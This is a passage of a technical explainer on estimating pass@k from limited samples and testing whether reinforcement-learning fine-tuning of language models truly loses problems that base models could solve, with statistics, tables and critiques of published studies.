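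If the explanation is right, most losses should be on problems that the base model rarely solves in one attempt but usually or often solves in 256. The paper defines these as problems with p between roughly 0.002 and 0.10, and reports that GRPO training lowered pass@256 on them by 39 points, averaged over three runs. However, its figures conflict, because its appendix gives an average of 201 lost problems in the full set of 3,000 but 654 in this subset alone.

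The first of its three GRPO runs also matches Yue and colleagues' step-150 checkpoint to the decimal in pass@1 and pass@256 on both Omni-MATH and MATH, although the paper describes a separate run of 1,000 steps. The two-family model is a useful way to think about the trade-off, but these results are weak evidence that it describes real training.

### Are lost problems gone or only rarer?

In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether many more samples would recover lost problems. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines three or four given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 as 4 × 7 + 5 − 9. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, using one rollout per problem in each update and no drift penalty.

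The comparison is between the checkpoints at steps 50 and 275 because the base model rarely wrote answers in the required format. Pass@1 rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, while pass@256 fell from 59.6% to 38.5%. With 320 samples per problem, the earlier checkpoint solved 91 of 150 test problems. The later one solved 58 of those 91 and no others, so it had lost 33. Pass@256 at step 275 was still well above the base model's 22.8%.

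Zhou and Li then drew up to 2,048 samples from the later checkpoint for each of the 33 lost problems, and it solved none of them. They did the same for 33 matched problems that both checkpoints had solved, and the later checkpoint solved all of those within 64 samples.

With no success in 2,048 samples, p is probably below 0.15% for any one problem, at the 95% confidence level. Averaged over all 33 problems, p is probably below 0.005%. The average was 2.7% at step 50, so success became at least several hundred times rarer. The test can't show that p reached zero, because a model with p = 0.0001 on a problem would still fail all 2,048 attempts about 81% of the time.

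The matched problems show that the sampling and checking worked, but not that 2,048 samples are enough to find a rare solution. They came from a set on which the later checkpoint succeeded in 74% of single attempts, so it was almost certain to solve them within 64 attempts. Problems that the later checkpoint still solved about once in 500 attempts would have been a better comparison.

On the 33 lost problems, none of the later checkpoint's original 320 samples per problem contained an answer that the checker could read. The model may have kept searching until it reached the limit of 256 tokens, in which case a longer limit might have recovered some of these problems. It might instead have found solutions but failed to present them properly. The first explanation seems to fit better with the results across all 150 problems, where 29.0% of the model's samples contained a readable answer and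 28.5% were correct, so it seldom gave a readable answer unless it had found a solution.

The sampling settings also affect how many problems a model appears able to solve. Zhou and Li used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9. If every correct solution needs a token that this top-p excludes, no number of samples will produce one. When they raised the temperature to 2.0 and replaced top-p with a different filter for unlikely tokens, the later checkpoint's pass@64 rose from 37.7% to 46.7%, while its pass@1 fell from 28.4% to 23.8%. The higher pass@64 means it solved about 70 of the 150 problems within 64 attempts, compared with 58 within 320 attempts at the original settings. It could therefore solve at least a dozen problems that it had failed in all 320 earlier attempts. Zhou and Li don't report how many of these were among the 33 lost problems.

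They also took the model's failed attempts at the lost problems and, at the point where it was about to try again, added the first number and operator of a valid solution, such as "4 ×", as a hint. The model then found a valid solution 22.7% of the time, compared with 11.7% when nothing was added and 6.9% when the added opening couldn't lead to a valid solution. It had therefore kept much of the arithmetic ability it needed for these problems, even though it had solved none of them in 2,048 ordinary attempts each.

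The success without a hint is hard to reconcile with an average p below 0.005%. Restarting from a selected failed attempt evidently gave the model a much better chance than starting from scratch. The experiment doesn't show why, but the model may have already ruled out some wrong expressions or had more tokens left.

A correct solution can disappear from the samples during training because the model almost never starts it, even if it could still finish it. Zhou and Li took valid solutions generated by a separate program and measured how likely the model was to write them at training steps 25 and 275. Between those steps, tokens before the first operator became about 90 times less likely on average, while later tokens became only about 1.3 times less likely.

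When the model is given an opening it doesn't use on its own, its ability to finish the solution varies. It had used 28 openings regularly at step 50 but never in 320 samples at step 275. Given these openings, the step 275 model produced a matching valid solution 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.5% at step 50, so the ability had not declined. For a broader set of 276 openings that the step 275 model never used, the success rate was 8.7%.

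## How is pass@k estimated from a limited number of samples?

The most direct way to estimate pass@k is to draw k samples per problem and report the share of problems with at least one correct sample. Chen and colleagues avoided this method because its results can vary a lot from run to run. They instead drew 200 samples per problem and estimated pass@k for k up to 100 with a formula that later studies routinely use.

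### Counting subsets

Suppose that c of the n samples for a problem are correct. The formula gives the share of all possible selections of k samples that include at least one correct one. There are C(n, k) = n!/(k!(n − k)!) ways to choose k samples from n. A selection contains no success only if all k come from the n − c wrong samples, and there are C(n − c, k) such selections. Therefore

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

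Five samples, A to E, form ten possible pairs. If only A and B are correct, three of those pairs (CD, CE and DE) contain no correct sample, so the pass@2 estimate is 1 − 3/10, or 70%. If fewer than k samples are wrong, every selection of k samples includes a correct one and the pass@k estimate is 100%.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated evaluations equals the true pass@k. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) gives a short proof. Any k of the n independent samples are also independent, so the chance that they include a success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The formula gives the fraction of all such selections that include a success, so its expected value is also 1 − (1 − p)^k. The overlap between selections affects how much the estimate varies but not its expected value.

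Computing the formula directly can fail because the binomial coefficients become enormous. C(2048, 1024) has 615 digits, while standard double-precision numbers stop at about 1.8 × 10^308. Programs avoid this by multiplying a series of ratios:

C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) = (n − c)/n × (n − c − 1)/(n − 1) × … × (n − c − k + 1)/(n − k + 1)

Each factor is the chance that the next sample selected is wrong, given that all the previous ones were. For the five samples above, this gives 3/5 × 2/4 = 0.3, as before. An equivalent product has c factors of the form 1 − k/i, with i running from n − c + 1 to n. In the example, this is (1 − 2/4) × (1 − 2/5) = 0.3.

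### Why the plug-in estimate is too low

A simpler formula is the plug-in estimate, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, which treats the observed success rate as if it were p. For the five samples, it gives 1 − 0.6², or 64% instead of 70%. The plug-in formula in effect selects k samples with replacement, so it can pick the same wrong sample twice. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) points out that reusing an observed run is not equivalent to making a fresh attempt, though it discusses a related metric, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

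On average, the plug-in estimate is too low for any k above 1 unless p is 0 or 1, again because 1 − (1 − p)^k is concave. Although c/n equals p on average, an overestimate of p raises the pass@k estimate by less than an equally large underestimate lowers it.

The bias can be large. With p = 0.01 and n = k = 100, the true pass@100 is 63.4%. About 37% of the time, none of the 100 samples is correct and the plug-in estimate is zero. Another 37% of the time, exactly one is correct and the estimate equals the true value. The remaining batches have two or more correct samples and give higher estimates, but these can't exceed 100%, so the average estimate is only about 47%.

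| p | True pass@100 | Average plug-in estimate, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 63.4% | 47.1% |
| 0.02 | 86.7% | 72.2% |
| 0.05 | 99.4% | 96.1% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |

The bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. With 1,000 samples, the average estimate for p = 0.01 would be 61.6%, less than two percentage points too low.

This bias can hide regressions because it is concentrated on problems that a model rarely solves. If the starting model has more of these problems than the fine-tuned model, the plug-in estimate understates the starting model's pass@k more. Suppose the starting model has p = 0.01 on every problem in a set, while the fine-tuned model has p = 0.5 on 55% of them and zero on the rest. True pass@100 falls from 63.4% to 55%. With 100 samples per problem, the plug-in estimates would average 47% for the starting model and 55% for the fine-tuned model,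 showing a gain of about eight points despite a true loss of about the same size.

### How many samples are enough?

The unbiased formula is right on average, but a single evaluation can still be far off. The worst case is n = k, where the only possible selection is the whole batch, so each problem scores 100% if any sample was correct and 0% otherwise. With 256 samples, one success counts the same as 200. This is no better than the direct method of drawing k samples and checking for a success. Counts of lost problems always have this weakness, because they record only whether a model succeeded at least once in the batch.

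Extra samples help because they provide many different selections of size k. Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance of the estimate for one problem by considering how much two such selections overlap:

variance = Σ P(r) × [(1 − p)^(2k − r) − (1 − p)^(2k)]

Here P(r) is the probability that two randomly chosen selections of size k share exactly r samples, and the sum runs over r from 1 to k. When n = k, the two selections are identical, so r is always k and the variance is (1 − p)^k − (1 − p)^(2k). When n is much larger than k, most pairs of selections share few samples. Walder and Karkhanis show that the variance is then close to k²p(1 − p)^(2k − 1)/n, which falls as n grows.

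For p = 0.01 and k = 100, the standard deviation of the estimate is 48 percentage points with 100 samples, 30 with 200, 20 with 400 and 12 with 1,000. The large-n approximation gives 37 points at n = 100, so it underestimates the standard deviation when n is close to k.

In *MaP*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) used the same approximation to argue that pass@k is a low-variance score for tracking a model during pretraining. They measured pass@16 from 16 samples. This estimate has a much lower standard deviation than scoring a single attempt when p = 0.3 (6 points instead of 46), but a much higher one when p = 0.05 (50 points instead of 22). On GSM8K, pass@16 tracked training progress more closely than pass@1 did, but that does not guarantee precision on a hard benchmark, where most values of p are small.

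Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck*, recommend drawing at least two to four times as many samples as the largest k. They calculated the worst-case margin of error by assuming that every problem has the value of p that maximizes the variance. The table gives the resulting 95% margins in percentage points. The paper does not report the figures for n = k or for the AIME at n = 2k, which were calculated here with the same method.

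| Benchmark | Problems | n = k | n = 2k | n = 4k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (programming) | 974 | ±3.1 | ±2.0 | ±1.4 |
| MATH | 500 | ±4.4 | ±2.9 | ±1.9 |
| HumanEval | 164 | ±7.7 | ±5.0 | ±3.4 |
| AIME | 30 | ±17.9 | ±11.7 | ±7.9 |

The margins depend mainly on the ratio of n to k, which is why the recommended n is a multiple of k. Fang and colleagues calculated them for k = 16 and k = 32, but they would be similar for k = 256 with 512 or 1,024 samples. Actual errors are usually smaller, because p differs between problems and is often close to zero or one. Even so, ±7.9 points on the AIME is more than two problems, and the margins don't include the separate uncertainty from testing on so few problems.

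Routine checks often use fewer samples. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) used 20 samples per problem during training and 128 for its more thorough evaluations. By the two-to-four-times rule, 20 samples support values of k up to 5–10, and 128 support values up to 32–64. The formula gives an estimate for any k up to n, but on a hard benchmark the estimates at the largest values of k are usually the least reliable.

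A pass@k curve can be smooth and still be imprecise. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that the estimates for different values of k come from the same samples and are not independent. For one problem with a fixed n, they all follow from c, the number of correct samples. If the model was lucky on a hard problem, the whole curve is too high, and its shape doesn't reveal the error.

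### No successes in n samples

If c = 0, the estimate of pass@k is zero for every k up to n. This doesn't mean that p is zero. A model with success probability p fails all n attempts with probability (1 − p)^n, so the largest p that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, the upper 95% bound on p after n failures and no successes is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. The bound is about 1.2% after 256 failures, 0.3% after 1,024, and 0.03% after 10,000.

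A model with a success probability of 1.2%, the upper bound, would solve the problem at least once in 95% of batches of 256 attempts. Zero successes in 256 attempts is therefore compatible with a problem that the model normally solves within 256 attempts. Most problems with zero successes will have a much lower p, but one batch isn't enough to identify which ones.

Error bars often hide this uncertainty. Milletarì and Kundu note that estimating the standard error by putting c/n into the variance formula gives exactly zero when c = 0. A problem with no successes then appears to be the most precisely measured in the set. The same happens when every sample is correct.

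Combining several such problems gives a much tighter bound on their average p, as it did for Zhou and Li's 33 lost puzzles. But if evaluators chose the problems because the first batch of samples contained no successes, they need fresh samples to calculate the bound. Choosing problems this way guarantees the original failures, so those failures can't count as evidence that p is low.

Bayesian methods avoid an estimate of exactly zero by combining the observed results with a prior, an assumption about which values of the success probability p are plausible before sampling. Milletarì and Kundu cite a Bayesian alternative to pass@k by Hariri and colleagues that gives a range of credible values for each p. The choice of prior strongly affects the estimate when there are no successes. If every p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand, then after 256 failures there is a 50% chance that the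 next 256 attempts will include a success. With a prior that puts much more weight near zero (a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 1), the chance is 7%.

### Predicting pass@k beyond the number of samples

No formula can give an unbiased estimate of pass@k from fewer than k samples. Walder and Karkhanis derive this from a theorem that Kolmogorov published in 1950. An estimator assigns some value g(c) to each possible number of successes, and its expected value is

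Σ g(c) × C(n, c) × p^c × (1 − p)^(n − c)

Whatever values g takes, this expected value is a polynomial in p of degree at most n. The target, 1 − (1 − p)^k, has degree k, so the two can't be equal for every p if n is smaller than k. For example, with a single sample, the expected value of any estimator is a straight line in p, while pass@2 is the curve 2p − p². Any estimate for k above n must therefore rely on an assumption about the values of p.

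Researchers commonly assume that the pass@k curve follows a power law. Brown and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of pass@k often falls roughly in proportion to k^(−b) for a constant b. This is surprising because the chance of total failure on any single problem, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) attribute the difference to problems with p near zero, whose density sets the exponent b, as described earlier for very large k. They also prove the converse under mild conditions, that if pass@k follows a power law in k, the density of problems near p = 0 must follow one too. On 128 MATH problems, they confirmed that the Pythia models improved exponentially on each problem while the average followed a power law.

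A small sample gives little information about problems with p near zero. For example, two sets of 100 problems might differ only in 20 problems, which have p = 0.0001 in the first set and p = 0 in the second. With 100 samples per problem, there is an 82% chance of seeing no success on any of those 20 in the first set, so the two sets would look the same. Yet at k = 10,000, the model would solve about 13 of the 20 in the first set and none in the second.

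The usual way to extrapolate pass@k is to plot the estimates on logarithmic scales, fit a straight line, and extend it to larger k. Kazdan and colleagues identify several problems with this method. The fit treats the estimates at different k as independent and equally precise, but they are neither. The curve may not follow a power law, or may do so only at k well beyond the data. Moderately hard problems can determine the slope at small k, while a few very hard ones determine it at large k. In that case, a line fitted to the early points will have the wrong slope at large k. In their tests, such lines often predicted success rates above 100%.

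A better approach is to fit a distribution of p to the success counts and calculate pass@k from it. Kazdan and colleagues assume that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. They choose the values that make the observed counts most likely, which gives

predicted pass@k = 1 − [β/(α + β)] × [(β + 1)/(α + β + 1)] × … × [(β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)]

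They also let the number of samples vary between problems. Each new sample goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, or to the least-sampled one if several are tied. Knowing whether p is 0.25 or 0.75 helps little to predict pass@k at large k. In a simplified version of the estimator, the most useful problems to sample are those with p near 1/(2k), which is 0.0005 for k = 1,000.

They tested the method on existing sets of 10,000 samples for each of 100 to 200 problems, including problems from MATH and CodeContests. They made predictions from a small part of the data and compared them with pass@k calculated from all of it. The predictions were closer to the full results than those from the straight-line method or an earlier beta fit by Schaeffer and colleagues, which tended to be too low at large k. On real data, they could not clearly separate the benefit of the sampling strategy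 from that of the new fit, though the strategy helped on some simulated sets.

In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) extend this approach to mixtures of up to four beta distributions and add confidence intervals. They tested it on 104 combinations of models and benchmarks with 80 samples per problem, and one of their scores was the average of pass@1 to pass@60. When estimating this score from ten samples per problem, the mixture had an average error of 2.9 points, compared with 5.1 for the plug-in estimate. Once the number of samples reached k, the unbiased formula was more accurate than the mixture, so they recommend the mixture only when k exceeds the number of samples.

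With five samples for each of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME, their 95% intervals at k = 60 were 25 to 30 points wide. The intervals contained the 80-sample result for all 20 models, but few of the regressions in published comparisons are large enough to detect with intervals that wide.

Predicting where a starting model will overtake its fine-tuned version is especially risky. A beta distribution cannot give a share of the problems a success probability of exactly zero, so every fitted curve approaches 100% as k grows, even if the model can no longer solve some problems at all. At large enough k, the model with the larger α always leads. The fitted α depends heavily on the problems with the fewest successes, and Kazdan and colleagues could not check success probabilities below about 0.0001 even with 10,000 samples. A crossover predicted at k greater than n justifies drawing more samples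 but isn't evidence of a regression.

### Faults that more samples don't fix

All these methods assume that the samples are independent and correctly graded. Samples can fail to be independent if the evaluator reuses a random seed, the number that determines the sampling software's sequence of random draws. For example, if an evaluator runs four batches of 64 samples from the same seed, the result may be the same 64 solutions repeated four times. Pass@1 will still be right on average, so the error is easy to miss. But for a problem with p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 47%, instead of the 92% expected from 256 independent samples. Checking for identical long solutions usually reveals the repetition. Using the same seeds for two different models doesn't cause this problem, because each model's samples remain independent of one another.

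The formula also gives biased estimates if sampling stops early. Wang and colleagues suggest saving computation by stopping after the first success on each problem. The evaluator can still tell whether the first k samples included a success, but n is no longer fixed in advance. If the evaluator enters c = 1 and the number of samples drawn as n, the estimates will be too high. For a problem with p = 0.01 and no limit on attempts, the pass@1 estimate would average 4.7% instead of 1%.

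*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes a cruder mistake, in which evaluators generate one program and use its number of test cases as n. If the program passes six of ten tests, setting n = 10, c = 6 and k = 5 gives a pass@5 of 100%, because any five of the tests include at least one that it passed. But the program is wrong because it failed four tests, and evaluators can infer very little from one program about what four more attempts would achieve.

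A limit on response length lowers p itself by cutting off solutions before they reach an answer. If it cuts off half of the correct solutions to a problem with p = 0.01, pass@100 falls from 63% to 39%. On a problem with p = 0.5, the same loss has almost no effect on pass@100. A limit can therefore create a false regression if fine-tuning has made solutions longer, or hide a real one if the starting model's solutions are longer. Leaving unfinished samples out of n does not fix this, because the estimate then covers only solutions short enough to finish. Reporting the share of unfinished samples for each model at least shows whether the limit affected the models differently.

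Rejecting correct solutions has the same effect as cutting them off. Accepting wrong ones does more damage at large k. If a verifier accepts one wrong solution in 200 at random, a model that can't solve a problem will appear to have a pass@256 of 72% on it, while its pass@1 rises by only half a percentage point. Real verifier errors are less random, since a weak set of unit tests tends to accept the same kinds of wrong program every time, but one accepted program is still enough to mark a problem as solved. Checking solutions by hand is therefore most useful for problems with only one or two successes, where a single marking error can decide whether the problem counts as lost.

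## When is a difference between two pass@k curves more than noise?

A gap between two pass@k curves can come from sampling noise, because each model would solve a slightly different set of problems if its answers were sampled again. It can also come from the choice of problems, because another test of the same kind might favour the other model. Drawing more samples per problem reduces only the sampling noise.

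This matters most on small benchmarks. The AIME has 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. Suppose a model has a pass@256 of 70% because it almost always solves 21 of the problems within 256 attempts and almost never solves the other nine. Unlimited samples would give the exact score on these 30 problems, but as an estimate for AIME problems in general, that score would still have a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/30), or 8.4 points.

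Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, separates the two sources in a formula for the difference between two models tested on the same m problems:

variance of the difference = (variation between problems + sampling noise within problems) / m

More samples per problem shrink only the second term in the brackets, while more problems reduce the effect of both terms. To compare two designs that each used about a million samples in total, Yang simulated tests of DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model made by further reinforcement learning on a distilled DeepSeek model. With 4,000 problems and 128 samples per problem from each model, a strict test detected in 88% of simulations that DeepScaleR falls behind its starting model. With 1,000 problems and 512 samples per problem, the detection rate was only 49%.

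### Comparing the models problem by problem

A problem that is hard for the starting model is usually hard for the fine-tuned one too, so an unusually hard test lowers both scores. Much of this effect cancels out if the evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's on each problem and calculates the standard error from the spread of those differences.

Pairing makes a large difference to the 2024 AIME result from Yue and colleagues, in which Qwen2.5-7B went from 23 solved problems to 19. If the two scores came from separate sets of 30 problems, the 13.3-point fall would be 1.1 standard errors. But both scores come from the same 30 problems, and the outcome changed on only four, all of them losses. The paired standard error is about 6.3 points, so the fall is 2.1 standard errors.

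A result of 2.1 standard errors would normally count as significant, but that rule is unreliable when only four problems changed. An exact sign test is safer. It ignores the unchanged problems and calculates the probability that the rest would split at least this unevenly if losses and gains were equally likely. Four changes all go the same way with probability 2 × 0.5⁴, so the p-value is 0.125. With no gains, five losses would give 0.0625 and six would give 0.031. The test therefore needs at least six losses to give a p-value below 0.05, however many samples the evaluator draws. On the block of LiveCodeBench problems that Yue and colleagues list, the tuned model lost four and gained one, for a p-value of 0.375.

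Their larger tests give mixed results. The fall in pass@256 from 69.1% to 63.9% on 821 Omni-MATH problems is about 2.2 unpaired standard errors. The published totals don't allow a paired test, but pairing would probably strengthen the result. If the net loss of 43 problems consisted of 60 losses and 17 gains, for instance, it would be nearly five standard errors. On 500 MATH problems, the fall from 96.2% to 95.4% is only 0.6 unpaired standard errors. This is a net loss of four problems, for which the lowest possible p-value is again 0.125, reached only if the model lost four problems and gained none.

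We can apply the same test to the counts of gained and lost problems that Wu and colleagues published. ProRL's second version lost 175 problems and gained 48, a difference far too large to be chance. The two 14-billion-parameter models in their data each lost 23 problems, but AceReason gained eight and Phi-4-reasoning-plus gained 16. The p-values are about 0.01 for AceReason and 0.34 for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, so of these two, only AceReason's net loss is clearly more than noise.

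### Why separate error bars can't establish a crossover

An ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of an estimate. At a single k chosen in advance, it misses the true value about 5% of the time. Someone who scans a curve from k = 1 to k = 128 for any interval that excludes zero has many more chances to be misled. A long run of such intervals doesn't add much evidence, because the estimates at neighbouring k are not independent. A crossover also involves two claims, that the fine-tuned model is ahead at some k and that it is behind at a larger one.

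Yang's solution is a simultaneous band, which is wide enough to contain the whole true curve 95% of the time. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each problem, subtract the starting model's estimated pass@k from the trained model's at every k. The average over all problems is the difference curve.
2. Draw one random number per problem from a standard normal distribution and multiply that problem's deviations from the average, at every k, by the same number. Combining the results over all problems gives a simulated error curve. Using one number for every k keeps neighbouring errors as closely related as they are in the data.
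3. Repeat this 4,000 times and record the largest error at any k each time, measured in standard errors. The value that 95% of the repetitions stay below sets the width of the band.

For DeepScaleR, the band extends about 2.55 standard errors to each side. A Bonferroni correction, which treats the 128 values of k as separate tests, would widen that to about 3.55. This correction misses real differences because it ignores how closely the estimates are related. In a simulation based on ProRL, it detected the trained model's loss 11% of the time, compared with 22% for Yang's method.

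Yang counts a crossover as established only if the entire band is above zero at some k and below zero at a larger one. DeepScaleR meets this standard on 1,060 competition problems, with 128 samples per problem from each model:

| k | DeepScaleR's lead (points) | 95% simultaneous band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +7.6 | +6.6 to +8.6 |
| 10 | +1.0 | +0.1 to +2.0 |
| 24 | −0.1 | −1.2 to +0.9 |
| 61 | −1.2 | −2.5 to −0.01 |
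| 128 | −2.0 | −3.6 to −0.4 |

The estimated difference first drops below zero at k = 22, but the data only show that the crossover is between k = 11 and k = 61.

### Which published crossovers survive?

Yang retested four of the models behind Yue and colleagues' mathematics results, using 1,000 problems and a limit of about 8,000 tokens per response. The other four models in the table below were tested on the 1,060-problem test, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. Each p-value comes from a test of whether the trained model falls behind at any k up to 128.

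| Starting model and training | Estimated crossover | p-value | Crossover supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, SimpleRL-Zoo | 25 | 0.017 | Narrowly |
| Qwen2.5-14B, SimpleRL-Zoo | 34 | 0.15 | No |
| Qwen2.5-32B, SimpleRL-Zoo | 34 | 0.050 | No |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SimpleRL-Zoo | 74 | 0.41 | No |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, DeepScaleR | 22 | 0.003 | Yes, between 11 and 61 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, ProRL | 25 | 0.002 | Yes, between 12 and 63 |
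| R1-Distill-7B, AceReason | None | Over 0.99 | No |
| R1-Distill-7B, Skywork-OR1 | 15 | 0.66 | No |

The Qwen2.5-7B result is not statistically significant after correcting for testing four models, which requires the smallest of the four p-values to be below 0.0125. Of the eight, only DeepScaleR and ProRL have crossovers that are distinguishable from noise.

The failures are weaker evidence than they may seem. The estimated curves still crossed for all four of Yue and colleagues' models, and Yang's test does not take into account that these models showed the same pattern on several other benchmarks. A real loss of one or two points is also easy to miss with 1,000 problems. For ProRL with a limit of about 16,000 tokens and 256 samples per problem, Yang estimates a 21% chance of detecting the loss, and raising that to 80% would take about 8,000 problems. The results for AceReason and Skywork-OR1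 apply only up to k = 128. With thousands of samples per problem, Wu and colleagues found that both of these 7-billion-parameter models lost at least twice as many problems as they gained.

The limit on response length alone can change whether two curves show a supported crossover. On the same 1,000 problems, DeepScaleR and its starting model had no crossover with a limit of 8,000 tokens, an unsupported one with 16,000 and a supported one with 32,000. At 8,000, 30.6% of the starting model's responses ran out of tokens, compared with 12.2% of DeepScaleR's, which hid part of what the starting model could do. At 32,000, the figures were 5.6% and 0.4%. The starting model's responses were still cut off more often, so truncation can't explain why it overtakes DeepScaleR.

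### Similar problems with opposite outcomes

In the two-family model described earlier, the outcome of training depends only on the starting success probability. Yang's data don't fit such a rule. The 1.5-billion-parameter starting model solved two 2024 AIME problems equally often, in 14 of 128 attempts each. After ProRL, the model solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Sampling luck can't explain this gap, because it appeared in both halves when Yang split the 128 attempts, with 53 and 52 successes on the first problem and none on the second.

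Yang therefore models training as a redistribution that maps each starting success probability to a weighted range of probabilities after training. This spread lowers pass@k at large k, even if the average success probability rises, because of the concavity described earlier. To find out how much the spread matters, Yang replaced each range with its average and recalculated the curves. ProRL's crossover disappeared and DeepScaleR's moved from k = 23 to k = 51. This suggests that training raised the success rate on many hard problems and nearly eliminated success on a few others of similar difficulty, rather than simply making hard problems worse as a group.

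A second argument in the paper is less convincing. Of the 1,060 problems, DeepScaleR never solved 33 that its starting model had solved, and removing these 33 turns its 2.0-point deficit at k = 128 into a 1.2-point lead. But each model had exactly 128 samples per problem, so the difference at k = 128 is the 12 problems gained minus the 33 lost, divided by the total. Removing every loss and keeping every gain would produce a lead whatever caused the losses.

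About 99% of DeepScaleR's responses to the 33 problems ended with a readable answer, so the length limit does not explain the failures. On a typical lost problem, one wrong answer made up 51% of the responses, compared with 32% on similarly hard problems that the model still solved. This is consistent with the model having converged on a wrong solution.

### Evaluation seeds and training seeds

Rerunning the evaluation with a new random seed draws new samples from the same model, while rerunning training with a new seed produces a different model.

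In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested published reasoning models under standard conditions, with ten evaluation seeds on the AIME and AMC23 and three on larger benchmarks. The distilled 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 28.7% on the 2024 AIME, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. A single run could easily have shown a gain or loss of that size with no change to the model. The paper also mentions standard deviations of up to 15 points, but independent sampling on 30 problems can't produce one above about nine, so that figure probably describes the range between runs.

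Most of the models trained from this model by reinforcement learning showed no significant improvement in pass@1. The Open-RS developers, for example, had reported gains of 10–15% that did not reappear. DeepScaleR was the only one with significant gains across benchmarks, scoring 37.0% on the 2024 AIME. Reinforcement learning did usually bring significant gains when it started from Qwen2.5 base models. On Minerva, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 17.3% to between 30% and 35%, depending on the training method.

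The paper may judge the distilled model's successors somewhat too harshly. One of its main comparisons sets their improvements against the spread of single runs, but an average over ten runs is much more precise than any one run. STILL-3, which the paper classes as showing no significant improvement, gained 6.0 points on the 2024 AIME, or about 2.6 standard errors when comparing ten-run averages. On the 2025 AIME, however, it gained only 1.7 points, which is well within noise. Repeating the evaluation also doesn't measure how the models would compare on other problems.

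Hochlehnert and colleagues also looked for diversity collapse by comparing pass@k at k = 5 and k = 10, and found no consistent sign of it. Their test could hardly have found a crossover like DeepScaleR's, which Yang places between k = 11 and k = 61. DeepScaleR's lead on the 2024 AIME still shrank from 9.0 points at k = 1 to 0.2 at k = 10. On AMC23, its 6.1-point lead became a 1.7-point deficit, but that deficit amounts to less than one of the 40 problems.

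None of these tests measures variation between training runs. Training with another seed would produce different rollouts, reinforce different solutions and perhaps leave the model unable to solve a different set of problems. Comparing two checkpoints on more problems can show that one trained model lost coverage, but not that the training method usually has this effect. Suppose three runs changed pass@256 by −5, −1 and +1 points. The average change is −1.7, but a 95% interval for the method's average effect, based on the variation between these runs, would be about −9 to +6.

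In a controlled experiment, Yang trained four models from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO, varying the number of rollouts per problem or the strength of the drift penalty. On 3,000 new problems, all four fell behind the base model at values of k between 178 and 234, and at k = 4,096 they trailed it by 10 to 17 problems. Only one of the crossovers met the simultaneous-band standard, and that model's band included zero again at k = 4,096. The agreement among the four runs suggests that the loss doesn't depend on one unlucky run. But the runs aren't independent, because they shared a base model, training problems and test problems, and they don't measure seed variation directly, because their settings differed. A supervised fine-tuned model from the same base led the base model by 24 problems at k = 4,096, with a band entirely above zero.

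### Why lists of lost problems exaggerate the loss

A list of "lost" problems, which the starting model solved and the tuned model did not, over-represents those on which the starting model was lucky and the tuned model unlucky. Suppose both models have a success probability of 0.004 on each of 100 problems. With 256 samples per problem, each model would solve about 64. By chance alone, about 23 problems would count as lost and another 23 as gained.

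If the evaluator then drew 256 fresh samples from each model for the 23 lost problems, each model would solve about 15 of them. The original samples show a score of 23 to zero only because the evaluator chose problems that the starting model had solved and the fine-tuned model had not. Because the selection used both models' results, both need fresh samples.

The same effect complicates one of Yang's results. The starting model solved 27 of the competition problems exactly once in 128 attempts, and ProRL failed all 128 attempts on 44% of these. If every success probability had stayed at 1 in 128, about 37% would have dropped to zero by chance, so the 44% is little evidence of harm. But among the other problems, ProRL's typical success rate was seven times the starting model's, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

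In another test, at least nine of 22 losses held up when Yang drew fresh samples from both models. ProRL had failed all 256 attempts on 22 problems that its starting model had solved. Yang drew 4,096 more samples from ProRL for each problem, half of them without the top-p filter. ProRL solved nine of the problems at least once but still failed every attempt on the other 13. Yang also drew 256 fresh samples from the starting model on problems that ProRL still had not solved, and the starting model produced a complete correct solution to nine of them. The other losses may also be real, because a problem that ProRL solves once in 4,000 attempts may still be far harder for it than before.

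### A procedure for comparing two models

1. Choose k, the benchmark and the number of samples before looking at any results. An ordinary interval is enough for a single k. Searching the curve for a crossover requires a simultaneous band, and testing several models or benchmarks requires a further correction.

2. Give both models the same problems, response limit and answer checker, and run them on the same hardware and software. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that one model's score on the 2024 AIME varied by up to eight points between computing clusters.

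3. Calculate the difference in estimated pass@k on each problem, then resample the problems. From a set of 500, draw 500 with replacement, always keeping the two models' results for a problem together, and average the differences. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages gives an interval that reflects both the choice of problems and the luck of the samples.

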